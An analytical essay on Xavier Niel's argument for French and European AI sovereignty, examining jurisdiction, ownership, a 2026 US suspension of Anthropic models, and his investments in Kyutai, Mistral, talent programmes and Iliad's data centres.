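# Xavier Niel's case for French and European technological sovereignty in AI

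## Xavier Niel and the meaning of AI sovereignty

Xavier Niel is a French telecoms entrepreneur who founded the internet and mobile operator Free and controls its parent company, the Iliad group. He argues that France and Europe need AI models, researchers and computing power of their own, because otherwise they will depend on American and Chinese firms. This aim is usually called AI sovereignty, which means that a country or region can build, run and keep using AI without a foreign firm or government being able to prevent it.

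Niel co-founded France's first internet service provider in 1993 and launched Free in 1999, according to AI-Pulse's *Xavier Niel* (2025), his speaker biography for an AI conference that one of his companies hosts. Free won customers by undercutting the established operators, first on internet access and later on mobile plans. *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe's tech savior* (Walt, 2025) reports that Niel took Iliad private in 2021 and has owned 96% of it since. The group now has revenue of about €10 billion.

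Two Iliad businesses matter for AI. Scaleway, a cloud company, rents out computing over the internet, and OpCore runs data centres. Niel has also put money into people and start-ups. Kima Ventures, which he launched in 2010, gives early funding to more than 120 company founders a year. The school 42, founded in 2013, teaches coding without tuition fees and has students learn from one another. Station F, a start-up campus in a former rail yard in Paris, opened in 2017 and has room for about a thousand young companies. Niel was an early investor in Mistral AI, the French developer that Walt describes as Europe's biggest AI company. In November 2023, he co-founded Kyutai, a non-profit research lab in Paris, with the French shipping executive Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Kyutai practises open science, publishing its research with the code and models so that others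 can reproduce it and build on it.

Niel also has interests outside Europe. He sits on the boards of the American private equity firm KKR and, since September 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

### Four meanings of one phrase

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey point out that people have used "sovereignty" in technology policy to mean everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers in public purchasing. They prefer to ask which capabilities a state controls, in which part of the technology, and at what cost. For AI, it helps to separate where the data and machines are, whose law applies to the supplier, who owns the supplier, and who can in practice switch the service off.

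Location is the easiest of these to see, and probably the easiest to sell. A firm that keeps its records on servers in France benefits because French inspectors can visit the building and a French court can have the disks seized. But you can tell little from the servers' location about whose orders the operator has to follow.

The American Cloud Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a warrant demand data from an American company in a criminal investigation, even when the company stores the data abroad. An American hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) can therefore be required to hand over French data stored in a data centre outside Paris. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also obliges providers under US jurisdiction to help with the surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission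 d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, her report for a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, Chatelain (2026) warns that customers of such providers may in effect lose the protection of French and European law.

Ownership usually decides which law applies, and it can change even when nothing else does. The Netherlands vetoed an American group's purchase of the Dutch firm Solvinity, a case that Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026) treats as a sign of European alarm about dependence. The sale would have extended the reach of American law to Solvinity, though its servers would presumably have stayed where they were. Having French founders doesn't guarantee that a company will stay in France either. Hugging Face, an AI company with a French co-founder, started at Station F and then moved to New York.

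The power to switch a service off was largely theoretical for AI until 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everybody. Companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time because the duty to comply fell on the developer, Woodward and Rogoyski note, so hosting in Europe would not have helped.

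The interruption was short and partial. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls in time for access to start returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Customers who could fall back on an older model could get by. Still, legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called it the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model, whereas earlier rules had dealt with shipments of chips or transfers of a model's files. Such a power matters even when nobody uses it. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe still paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

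A foreign supplier's ability to shut off a service is a nuisance if the customer can replace it the same day, but a serious risk if migration would take a year. When Chatelain's inquiry assessed the software of French ministries, it looked at both the supplier's country of origin and the ability to substitute another product. Substitution is often slower than it first appears. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists the work that changing suppliers can involve, including rewriting applications, transferring large datasets and retraining staff.

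None of this requires self-sufficiency, though some advocates come close to asking for it. After the June cut-off, the French deputy Albertini (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, told the government that staying free meant mastering the whole chain, from talent and electricity to computers, chips and models. No country does that today. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even the United States and China rely on advanced lithography (the technique that prints circuits on silicon) and on Taiwanese chip factories. In their view, the stronger national programmes achieve something closer to "managed interdependence", with real control over how a country uses AI and a credible fallback if a supplier disappears. *Sovereign AI* (2025) likewise treats sovereignty as a matter of degree.

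### The layers of an AI system

A country can be strong in one part of AI and weak in another, so the question of who controls AI rarely has a single answer.

Most AI runs on GPUs, chips designed mainly by the American firm Nvidia, and AI chips are made mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. Data centres supply the chips with electricity and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the machines. The industry refers to chips, data centres and electricity together as compute.

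Developers use compute to train models. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A frontier model is among the most capable in the world at a given time. Applications, such as an assistant that helps a hospital write letters, are built on top of models. Every layer also needs skilled people, who can emigrate.

*Who Can Change Course?* draws on earlier work by Sheikh to show that a country or region can be strong in applications or regulation but weak in semiconductors or large-scale cloud. The European Union, for example, wants to build four or five AI gigafactories, which are very large, publicly and privately funded computing sites with about 100,000 processors each. The sites would be in Europe under European-led consortia, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the processors would still be imported.

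*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) goes further, arguing that a weakness at any layer limits control at all the layers above it, however sound those are. That seems right in the long run, but the effects arrive at very different speeds. Applications that use a foreign developer's online service stop within hours if the developer closes it. If a foreign government stops selling chips, those already installed keep working, and the damage builds up over years as they age and rivals buy better ones.

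The cost of control also differs between training a model and running it, which the industry calls "inference". Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state without frontier capability could secure domestic inference for its government and critical services at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training at the frontier costs billions, and the cost rises every year.

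### A French company, a Chinese model and American chips

Suppose a French insurer wants an AI system to sort its claims. It chooses Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2026. Open weights means that anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them. The insurer installs the model in France, on a French-owned cloud company's servers, which contain Nvidia GPUs. Is this arrangement sovereign?

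It is sovereign if judged by location. The claims stay on French machines, and Moonshot receives none of them, because the downloaded weights are a file that can run without any contact with the company.

By law it mostly is. The cloud company answers to French and European law, as long as it has no American parent or business through which a US court could reach it. Moonshot answers to Chinese law, but its only continuing hold on the insurer is the terms of its licence. The chips are the weaker point, since American export law governs their sale. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies, including France, preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the statutes behind it remain in force.

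The result is mixed if sovereignty means ownership. The insurer's day-to-day supplier is French, but a Chinese firm made the model. An American firm designed the chips, although the cloud company owns them.

No foreign company or government can easily stop the system tomorrow, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's description of open weights as a hedge that no producer government can switch off. That protection weakens over time, though, because Moonshot or the Chinese government could keep the next generation of models closed, and the US government could restrict the sale of new chips. In July 2026, the United States was also reported to be considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry that such rules could extend to its allies. They advise keeping a lawful copy of the weights, and the machines to run them, instead of trusting that the download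 will always be available.

The comparison with two other ways of buying the same kind of service makes the differences plainer.

| | Open Chinese model on a French-owned cloud | The same model on an American hyperscaler's servers in France | A closed American model, used as an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data and machines are | France | France | Wherever the provider runs its servers |
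| Whose law applies to the supplier | French and EU law | American law, alongside French and EU law | American law, alongside EU rules for services sold in Europe |
| Who owns the supplier | A French owner | An American company | An American company |
| Who can stop the service at once | The cloud company or a French or EU authority | The hyperscaler or Washington, though the customer can move its copy elsewhere | The developer or Washington, and the customer has no copy |

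Moonshot chose the training data and decided how the model should behave. The insurer can adapt the model but cannot fully check what it has learned, and none of the four meanings of sovereignty covers this risk.

So the insurer can keep running its AI for as long as the chips last. But neither the insurer nor France built the model, and neither could necessarily produce a successor of the same quality. Switching to a French model from Mistral would narrow that gap, but the chips would still be American.

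### Niel's thesis and when he has stated it

According to Walt, Niel argues that Europe, and France in particular, should be able to compete in technology with the United States and China as equals, and that this requires large investments in AI, spending on hardware and an end to the reliance on American cloud computing. In the Walt interview, he also wants European innovators to be free to find partners around the world, so he is not asking for self-sufficiency. He expects entrepreneurs to do most of the work, and told Walt, "Let's stop asking our politicians to do everything."

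Niel's main public statements begin with the launch of Kyutai in November 2023. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* describes the €200 million he committed then to the lab, a supercomputer for Scaleway and the ai-PULSE conference. In a Financial Times interview, summarised in Mobile Europe's *Tech tycoon Niel says Europe's AI start-ups must not 'cash out'*, he said that Europe could compete while spending far less than the American giants, so long as founders did not sell too early. In November 2024 he warned that Europe could become an "abandoned" continent (Prakash, 2024, *French tech mogul Xavier Niel warns that Europe will be reduced to an 'abandoned' continent*). His long interview with Walt came out in June 2025, and he gave a keynote at ai-PULSE later that year.

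Executives of Niel's companies also speak on the subject, but their statements do not necessarily reflect his views. *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that the head of Iliad complained, at the presentation of the group's results on 27 August 2026, that authorising an AI data centre in France takes two and a half years. Niel's own most recent major statement is a two-hour conversation at the school 42, dated 12 September 2026. In Le Grand Continent's *Pourquoi Xavier Niel ne veut pas être président* (2026), he calls for AI in schools and for technology to reindustrialise France, and rejects the prophecies of Silicon Valley.

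## Niel's argument and the objections to each premise

Niel has made his case in pieces over several years of interviews. He argues, roughly, that AI models carry the rules and habits of the people who build them, so Europeans should build some of their own. He says they have to do it soon, because latecomers to a technology market tend to lose. He thinks they can succeed because a good AI company needs less money than people suppose and France has the researchers. He also sees the work as a job for entrepreneurs more than for governments.

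Niel could be right about some of these premises and wrong about others. For instance, Europe might produce excellent AI companies that still run on American models.

### Foreign rules and foreign values

In a 2023 interview with Agence France-Presse, reported by Verdict, Niel said he did not want "algorithms for our children" to rely on American or Chinese friends. His more distinctive concern was that these friends, whom he called fantastic, perhaps had different rules and different uses for the technology. He also worried about data leaving France. In another statement that year, according to Total Telecom, he said Europe needed platforms on its own territory to protect its data. Location alone would not protect it, as the Cloud Act shows.

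Niel has said less about what European rules would change in a model's answers. Prakash reports that in 2024 he named privacy and transparency as the values that set European AI start-ups apart. Both values concern how a company treats its users more than what its model tells them, and EU privacy law already applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

Europe may not have to own a model to shape the model's values, because anyone who has the weights can repeat the later stage of its training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it English and taken from the web, and the model picks up the assumptions of that text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. This later training is far cheaper, and it determines much of what users notice, such as what the model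 refuses to discuss and how it talks about religion.

If the French education ministry wanted a homework tutor, it could download a Chinese model, retrain it on answers written by French teachers and run it on French machines. The American company Perplexity did something close to this in February 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although it owned no part of DeepSeek. Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that Chinese censors restrict, then trained the model on some 40,000 prompts related to them. The new version answered questions that the original had not answered directly, and in Perplexity's own tests it was about as good at reasoning as the original.

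This is a serious problem for Niel's premise because it offers European rules without European ownership. Ownership would not guarantee the result either, since a French developer's models will inherit many of the same assumptions if they are trained on the same English-heavy web.

A defender of Niel can reply that retraining corrects only what somebody thought to check. Perplexity knew where to look because Chinese censorship is well documented. Nobody has similarly documented how a model might slant its account of bankruptcy or parental authority. Retraining at this depth also requires the model's weights, which the leading American developers don't release for their best models. These points support a weaker premise than Niel's, that Europe needs people and machines able to adapt a strong model and some assurance that strong open models will continue to be released.

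Niel's conduct also fits the weaker premise better. A year after the AFP interview, he joined the board of ByteDance, where he is the only European among five directors, according to Walt. Its TikTok feed is probably the Chinese algorithm that European children encounter most often. His seat may give Europe a say in a product its children will use anyway, but it is awkward for someone who objects to foreign algorithms as such.

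### When Washington can stop the service

Another argument for European models concerns reliable access rather than values. A hospital might be satisfied with an American model's answers and still lose the service overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Its ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic thought the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

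The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), so for several days the government decided which organisations could use it. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc adds that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments.

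One might answer that such orders will stay rare because they hurt American companies. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) argues that the affair mainly showed that the American labs depend on Washington. At the G7 summit in Évian that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind defended worldwide access to AI, which their companies' expected revenues depend on. The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, predicted in the Assemblée nationale that the order would backfire and need adjusting.

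The government reversed its decision within three weeks. But Anthropic's commercial interest had not prevented the order, and lost sales would presumably matter less to Washington in a real conflict. A broader order could also have cut off access to Anthropic's older models. The sensible precaution is a fallback that runs in Europe, which can be somewhat weaker than the model it replaces.

Niel does not appear to have argued in public that Europe risks being cut off from foreign AI. He came closest in 2025, when he told Walt that Europe should break its reliance on American cloud computing. In his other interviews he talks about data, rules and economic decline. The risk of a cut-off is probably a better argument for his position than the one about values, but neither argument requires a French-made model. A downloaded Chinese model would keep running after a cut-off.

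### Is the window closing, or closed?

Niel argues for urgency by comparing AI to search engines. He told Wired in September 2024 that nobody who builds a search engine from scratch today can win, because they were not there 25 years ago. If Europe misses AI in the same way, he expects it to become "the nicest place in the world for museums". Two months later he warned in the Financial Times of "a very small continent abandoned for a few generations". Prakash reports all three remarks.

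The search market was hard to enter because Google learned from every query, paid to be the default on phones and browsers, and drew advertisers because it had the users. AI developers have weaker versions of these advantages. A programmer can try a rival's model in an afternoon, though moving a large organisation takes much longer. Researchers still publish many of their methods, and latecomers can download and study finished models.

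DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI in a way that no newcomer ever did with Google's search engine. It was founded in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had launched in full the month before. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, the final training run cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, excluding earlier research and experiments.

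But DeepSeek had advantages that a European start-up lacks. It grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs before American export controls began, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, whereas Mistral has to compete with it in Paris. DeepSeek is also as old as Mistral, so its success shows that a company could start a year or so behind and recover. That is weak evidence that a company starting in 2026 could do the same.

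Others think Niel is too hopeful. When he announced his first €200 million for AI, Tech.eu's *Xavier Niel invests €200M to bolster AI sovereignty and retain French talent* (2023) raised the question of whether it was too late. Atlantico's *Ne pas fracturer l'IA planétaire ?* (2026) treats the race in large consumer models as lost. It recommends that Europe turn to industrial AI, technical standards and "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave.

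Mobile Europe reports that Niel called the next two or three years crucial in the Financial Times interview. That period ends between November 2026 and November 2027, so by his estimate Europe has at most a year left.

A stronger reason for urgency than the search engine is that a leading developer may pull away faster than others can copy it if it can use its models to speed up its own research. That would make a recovery like DeepSeek's much harder. Niel does not seem to have argued this, and it would fit poorly with his scepticism about Silicon Valley's larger predictions.

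### What a few hundred million euros can buy

"I think we can create big things with a few hundred million euros," Niel said in the same interview. He expected AI to have dozens or even hundreds of winners. Fourteen months earlier, he had instead stressed that influence in AI takes supercomputers, and that for those "you have to invest massively", as Advanced Television's *Niel invests €200m in AI* (2023) quotes him. The two statements are compatible if the smaller sum is for starting a company and the larger one is for the machines it rents, though someone still has to pay for those machines. Niel has said that he could eventually contribute billions.

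The American companies are spending far more than Niel. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is roughly $25 million an hour. If Niel's "few hundred million" means €300 million, or about $350 million, Amazon would spend the same amount in about 14 hours.

The comparison with Amazon's budget has limits. The budget covers warehouses and delivery as well as data centres, and Amazon rents out much of its computing to other companies, which can include European start-ups. The figure measures how much capacity Amazon is building, not what a good model costs. Niel was speaking in 2024, when such budgets were far smaller, and he was talking about founding companies. The comparison does show that Europe could not own anything like Amazon's computing capacity at that price.

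Mistral is a fairer test. It was valued at €6 billion when Niel spoke to the Financial Times. According to *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026), it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, the largest funding round that any European technology company had completed. Investors evidently believe that a European developer can become very valuable. But the round was ten times the €300 million in the example above, and it would cover less than six days of Amazon's spending. A few hundred million euros may be enough to start such a company, but it no longer seems enough to keep one competitive.

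The money has not brought Mistral level with the leading developers of either closed or open-weight models. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight ones come from Chinese developers. Mistral released its newest large model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, with open weights in late October, The Next Web reported. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) presents the company as a symbol of both the hopes and the limits of European digital sovereignty.

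Niel's prediction of hundreds of winners is plausible if it includes companies that build applications. A start-up that reads medical scans or schedules trains can do very well without training a foundation model, including by building on an American one. His prediction could therefore come true without making Europe less dependent. Europe has few contenders among developers of the models themselves. When Mistral appeared before a National Assembly committee, the vice-chair, Isabelle Rauch, called it an exception whose main competitors all came from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*.

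Niel's claim about talent is better supported. In November 2024, he told engineering students that France was among the world's top four countries in AI and that no company or laboratory in the field worked without a French person, usually from their school (École Polytechnique, 2024). Mistral's co-founders Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample both studied there.

But the French researchers in every foreign laboratory have either left France or work there for a foreign employer. Niel knows this, and one aim of his 2023 investment was to bring engineers back from the big technology firms. He also told the students that talent in France costs less than in the United States and is less likely to quit every six months. Both are advantages for a founder, but the lower pay may put off a researcher with an offer from California. Niel argues that the quality of life in France makes up some of the difference,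 and he told Walt that Europe should not copy American working habits.

### Leaving it to entrepreneurs

"It is for us, normal people, to create companies," Niel told Walt. He thinks Europe has too few start-ups and too little ambition, and that founders give up too soon. He told the Financial Times that when a bigger company offers to buy a start-up, the business is probably worth two or three times the offer.

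Mistral's experience supports Niel's argument so far. If its founders had sold at the 2024 valuation, they would have given up a company that investors valued at more than three times as much within two years. But one success is weak evidence for a general rule. Buyers sometimes overpay, and people forget the start-ups that turned down a good offer and then failed. Niel also invests in start-ups, so he gains when founders hold out and the price rises.

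Even where Niel's arithmetic is right, it concerns the founder's wealth, and what is best for the founder may not be best for France. Suppose an American company offers five times what a French AI start-up is worth. The founder should accept according to Niel's reasoning about price, but refuse according to his reasoning about sovereignty. His partial answer is an appeal to duty. He asked the Polytechnique students to consider, if they succeeded, what they could give back and how they could help France remain an important country in AI. Some founders will listen, but their other shareholders may want to sell.

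Moving abroad can have much the same effect as selling. Walt cites a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which found that about 30% of Europe's billion-dollar start-ups moved to the United States between 2008 and 2021. Draghi blamed fragmented and inflexible rules across the EU's 27 countries. No founder can fix those rules alone, or shorten the long wait for data-centre permits, which Iliad's chief complains about. Niel's words allow for some government action, since he objects to asking politicians to do *everything*. He has been less clear about what they should do, and his own projects have benefited from a friendly government.

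### Risk and regulation

Niel has said little about the dangers of AI. In the introduction to its September 2026 conversation with him, Le Grand Continent writes that he refuses to believe the prophecies of Silicon Valley. The magazine's summary could refer to machines that outthink everyone, mass unemployment, human extinction or all of these. Niel also wants AI in schools, so he presumably thinks today's systems are safe enough for children under the right rules.

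Mensch, who runs Mistral, has been much blunter. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he accuses his American competitors of a "marketing of fear" and says that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop others catching up. Mensch has an obvious interest in the matter, and two days after the article appeared, the US government restricted Anthropic's own models, which does not appear to protect the company. Niel has invested in Mistral but does not speak for it, so it would be a mistake to attribute Mensch's views to him.

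Niel's position on regulation is unclear. In 2023 he wanted algorithms to follow European rules, and in 2024 he presented privacy and transparency as strengths of European companies. Prakash points out that these same strengths have contributed to a perception that the EU regulates AI too harshly and pushes competitors out of its market. Niel does not appear to have said which parts of the EU's AI law he would keep, or whether the most capable models need separate rules.

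He has said even less about the risks of open weights, although Kyutai releases its models openly. Retraining could turn a Chinese model into a French homework tutor, but it can also remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In June the US government was able to get Fable 5 switched off because Anthropic had kept the weights. If a developer had released an equally capable model for download, the government could at most have stopped new copies.

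## What Niel has built in models, talent and compute

Niel has put money into models, talent and compute. He has got furthest with models, though not with the kind that competes with ChatGPT.

### Kyutai and Mistral

In the summer of 2022, according to Fortune, the health-insurance entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve pitched Niel a two-page plan for a French AI non-profit backed by the state. Samuelian-Werve then teamed up with Arthur Mensch and two engineers from Meta, and they dropped the non-profit idea and founded Mistral. Niel invested in Mistral at the start. In November 2023 he also co-founded Kyutai, a privately funded French AI non-profit.

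Kyutai began with about €300 million. Iliad and CMA CGM, Rodolphe Saadé's shipping group, each contributed €100 million, according to CMA CGM's *Launch of Kyutai*. The source of the rest is less clear. The release names Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, as a co-founder but gives no sum for it. *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* (Berthelot and Patel, 2023) reports that Schmidt would invest an undisclosed amount through Schmidt Ventures. Others may have paid part of the remaining €100 million, since Niel mentioned many private partners at the launch.

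At the end of 2024, Kyutai had about twenty employees in one wing of a 17th-century mansion in Paris and could not match the budgets or salaries of the technology giants (Filloux, 2024, *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*). It chose to work on speech, where a small team could still do something new.

Voice assistants at the time usually chained three programs. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read the reply aloud. Each step added delay, and converting speech to text lost the speaker's tone. Kyutai's assistant, Moshi, works on the sound directly. It follows its own voice and the user's as two parallel streams, so Moshi and the user can interrupt each other. According to Kyutai's technical report, Moshi predicts each word as text just before the matching sound, which keeps its sentences coherent, and it can respond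 in about 200 milliseconds. Kyutai trained the underlying language model itself rather than building on an American one.

Kyutai showed Moshi in Paris on 3 July 2024. OpenAI had demonstrated a similar voice assistant in May and promised it within weeks, then delayed it until the autumn over safety concerns (Bergen, 2024, *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor*). Patrick Pérez, who runs Kyutai, called Moshi the first real-time voice assistant to be released. Niel said everything the lab had shown was "the best in class worldwide". This was generous, because although Moshi was very fast, its language model was small and knew far less than the one behind ChatGPT.

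Should Kyutai have waited too? An experimental prototype from a twenty-person lab reaches far fewer people than a new ChatGPT feature, so a mistake would have done less harm. But OpenAI could withdraw its assistant, whereas Kyutai published Moshi's weights that September and cannot take them back. Bergen reports that Hervé Jégou, the lab's chief science officer, addressed safety only briefly at the launch. He said that Kyutai would index the audio its AI generated and add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Both measures work reasonably well for a service that Kyutai runs itself but do much less for open weights, because anyone running a downloaded copy can remove the watermarking step, and Kyutai never receives the audio to index.

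Another difficulty is consent to the use of training data. Kyutai hired a voice actress, whom it called Alice, to give Moshi its voice, but the model learned what speech sounds like from about seven million hours of recordings. The technical report describes these as readily available, which does not establish whether the people recorded agreed to this use. Niel's case for European models rests partly on European rules, so a European lab's compliance with them matters more to his argument than it would to an American competitor's.

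In February 2025 Kyutai followed Moshi with Hibiki, which translates spoken French into spoken English while the person is still talking. It keeps the speaker's voice and adjusts its pace to the meaning of the sentence. Iliad said it beat existing systems on translation quality and naturalness, according to Mobile Europe's *Iliad to invest €3bn in AI infrastructure, launches AI assistant*. Hibiki can run on the user's own device, which is useful for sovereignty because a doctor, for example, could use it with a patient without sending the conversation to a cloud provider.

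Kyutai has since turned to world models. Its co-founder Alexandre Défossez expects the lab to build several for different uses (Journal du Net, *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage*, 2026). In October 2026 the lab released CADRE, a family of seven open models that compress video so that a world model has less to process. According to *Kyutai CADRE* (gen-ai.news, 2026), they handle 20 frames a second and react in under 230 milliseconds on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

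This research is useful, but Niel seemed to promise something different at the launch, when he said that Kyutai would provide reliable, high-performing models for the whole European AI ecosystem. A French bank that wants a general-purpose model cannot get one from Kyutai. Open science gives Europeans work that nobody can cut them off from, but it doesn't favour Europe, since an engineer at OpenAI can read the Moshi paper as easily as one at Mistral.

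The lab has also started to look for income. *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* (Musset, 2026) reports that it launched Kyutai Transfer in September 2026 to sell its technology to companies. Nine months earlier, Neil Zeghidour, one of its founding scientists, had launched a voice start-up called Gradium with $70 million from investors including Niel, Saadé and Schmidt. The New York venture firm FirstMark co-led the round. Such spin-offs may do more for the French economy than the lab's papers alone, but unlike a non-profit, they have shareholders and can receive takeover offers.

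Mistral is much closer to what Niel says Europe needs, but he has much less control over it. He was one of several seed investors, and the American venture firm Lightspeed led the first financing. Niel's companies have also brought Mistral customers. In February 2025 Free offered its 15.5 million mobile subscribers a year of Mistral's premium assistant, le Chat Pro, at no charge, after which it would cost €17.99 a month. Lennighan (2025), in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI*, doubts that many people would pay that much on top of a phone plan, particularly as Free's cheapest plan costs €2. Even so, the offer put Mistral's product in front of a fifth of the country in one day, which few European start-ups can do.

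### Training people and keeping them

The coding school 42 doesn't require a diploma. Applicants program intensively for several weeks, and those who do well enough can stay. This process finds capable people whom France's competitive exams overlooked. But the school trains software engineers, and the scientists who can design a new model usually train elsewhere.

French public institutions trained the six researchers who started Kyutai, and American companies gave many of them experience with large models. According to biographies that CMA CGM published, Défossez and Zeghidour studied at the École Normale Supérieure, Edouard Grave and Laurent Mazaré at Polytechnique, and Pérez at the École Centrale in Paris. Jégou built his reputation at Inria, the national computing institute. Several of them then spent years in Meta's or Google's laboratories, and Grave co-led the development of Meta's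 LLaMA model. Niel's contribution was to hire them, which is still valuable. Jégou, for example, had run Meta's AI laboratory in Paris, and his work now belongs to a French non-profit. Kyutai also takes interns and supervises doctoral students, so some of that experience passes to people who have never worked for Meta.

Station F and Kima Ventures help later, once someone has a company. Station F gives founders desks, advice and introductions, and Kima gives them a first cheque. Neither can do much to stop a company from leaving.

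Hugging Face, a Station F start-up, is now based in New York. It keeps only part of its operations in France, according to Lemonde in *NVIDIA and Scaleway Speed Development for European Startups and Enterprises*, an article on Nvidia's blog. It runs the website where developers around the world download open models, including Kyutai's and Mistral's. If it had stayed French, France would own one of the few parts of the AI industry that almost everybody uses. Instead, the company that distributes Europe's open models is American and must obey American orders.

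The loss is smaller than it looks, however. If Hugging Face had to remove Kyutai's files, Kyutai could put them on a French server the same day. Hugging Face still employs people in France, and Scaleway lists it as a customer. Some founders have also moved in the other direction. Berthelot and Patel report that Niel and Saadé invested in Poolside, an AI company whose American founders chose Paris as their base.

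A fair test of Niel's record would compare the companies he helped with similar ones he didn't, and count how many in each group were still European ten years later. Without that comparison, the favourable example of Mistral and the unfavourable one of Hugging Face are only anecdotes. Customers and large later investments probably do more than a campus to keep a company in France, and Niel's programmes for beginners don't provide them.

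### Iliad's €3 billion and the site at Montereau

When he launched Kyutai, Niel said of Europe, "We have all the computing power that's needed." Scaleway's AI cluster then had 1,016 Nvidia H100s. Iliad's later plans suggest that he, or at least his executives, soon came to think Europe needed more.

On the eve of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Iliad announced that it would invest €3 billion in AI, including €2.5 billion for its data-centre business, OpCore. Very little of this was new. Mobile Europe points out that Iliad had already announced at least €2.5 billion for OpCore in December 2024. The remaining €500 million appears to include Scaleway's machines and the €100 million for Kyutai from 2023. Lennighan concludes that the whole €3 billion was relabelled existing spending.

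The OpCore investment depended on a partnership with the French private equity firm InfraVia, which bought half of OpCore from Iliad. InfraVia (2025) announced the completion of the sale that April, with plans for new data centres of 100 megawatts or more. The sale let OpCore build far more than Iliad would probably have financed alone.

OpCore's biggest project is at Montereau, south-east of Paris, where the state-owned electricity company EDF closed a coal-fired power station in 2004. In late 2025 EDF and OpCore entered exclusive negotiations to build a data centre there. OpCore would invest about €4 billion, with a first opening in 2027. The site covers some 20 hectares and could draw up to 700 megawatts, according to *Free perd patience face à l'administration française* (Bada, 2026). For comparison, the head of Schneider Electric put the capacity of all French data centres at about 1.5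 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Whether Montereau serves European sovereignty will depend on who leases it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that an AI data centre costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, most of it for Nvidia's equipment. At that rate a full Montereau would cost around $35 billion. OpCore's €4 billion therefore presumably pays for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, or for a first phase, and somebody else will have to bring most of the chips. Thomas Reynaud, Iliad's chief executive, has described Montereau as a facility that Europe needs in order to control its digital destiny. But OpCore has long rented space to American hyperscalers, among other customers, and it named no tenants for Montereau when it announced the project. If Microsoft took the site, the French-owned building would be full of American computers under American management.

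The project also needs permits. In August 2026 Reynaud complained that a site of this size takes "two to two and a half years" to authorise before construction can start, even if nobody files a legal challenge. A wildlife survey covering all four seasons can take up to a year of that. Reynaud had given the government nineteen recommendations in January, including lighter procedures for former industrial sites that already have a grid connection. He accepted that the administration was only applying the law. Bada notes that a comparable American project can get approval in less than a year, sometimes with its own gas turbines.

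If the two and a half years began when EDF and OpCore announced their talks, construction would start in the spring of 2028, after the planned 2027 opening. That opening date can hold only if work on the permits began earlier or the authorities move faster than Reynaud expects. Iliad gains from quicker permits, so its account warrants some caution. But a two-year delay matters more in AI than in most industries, because the chips a developer first planned to use may be a generation old by the end of it.

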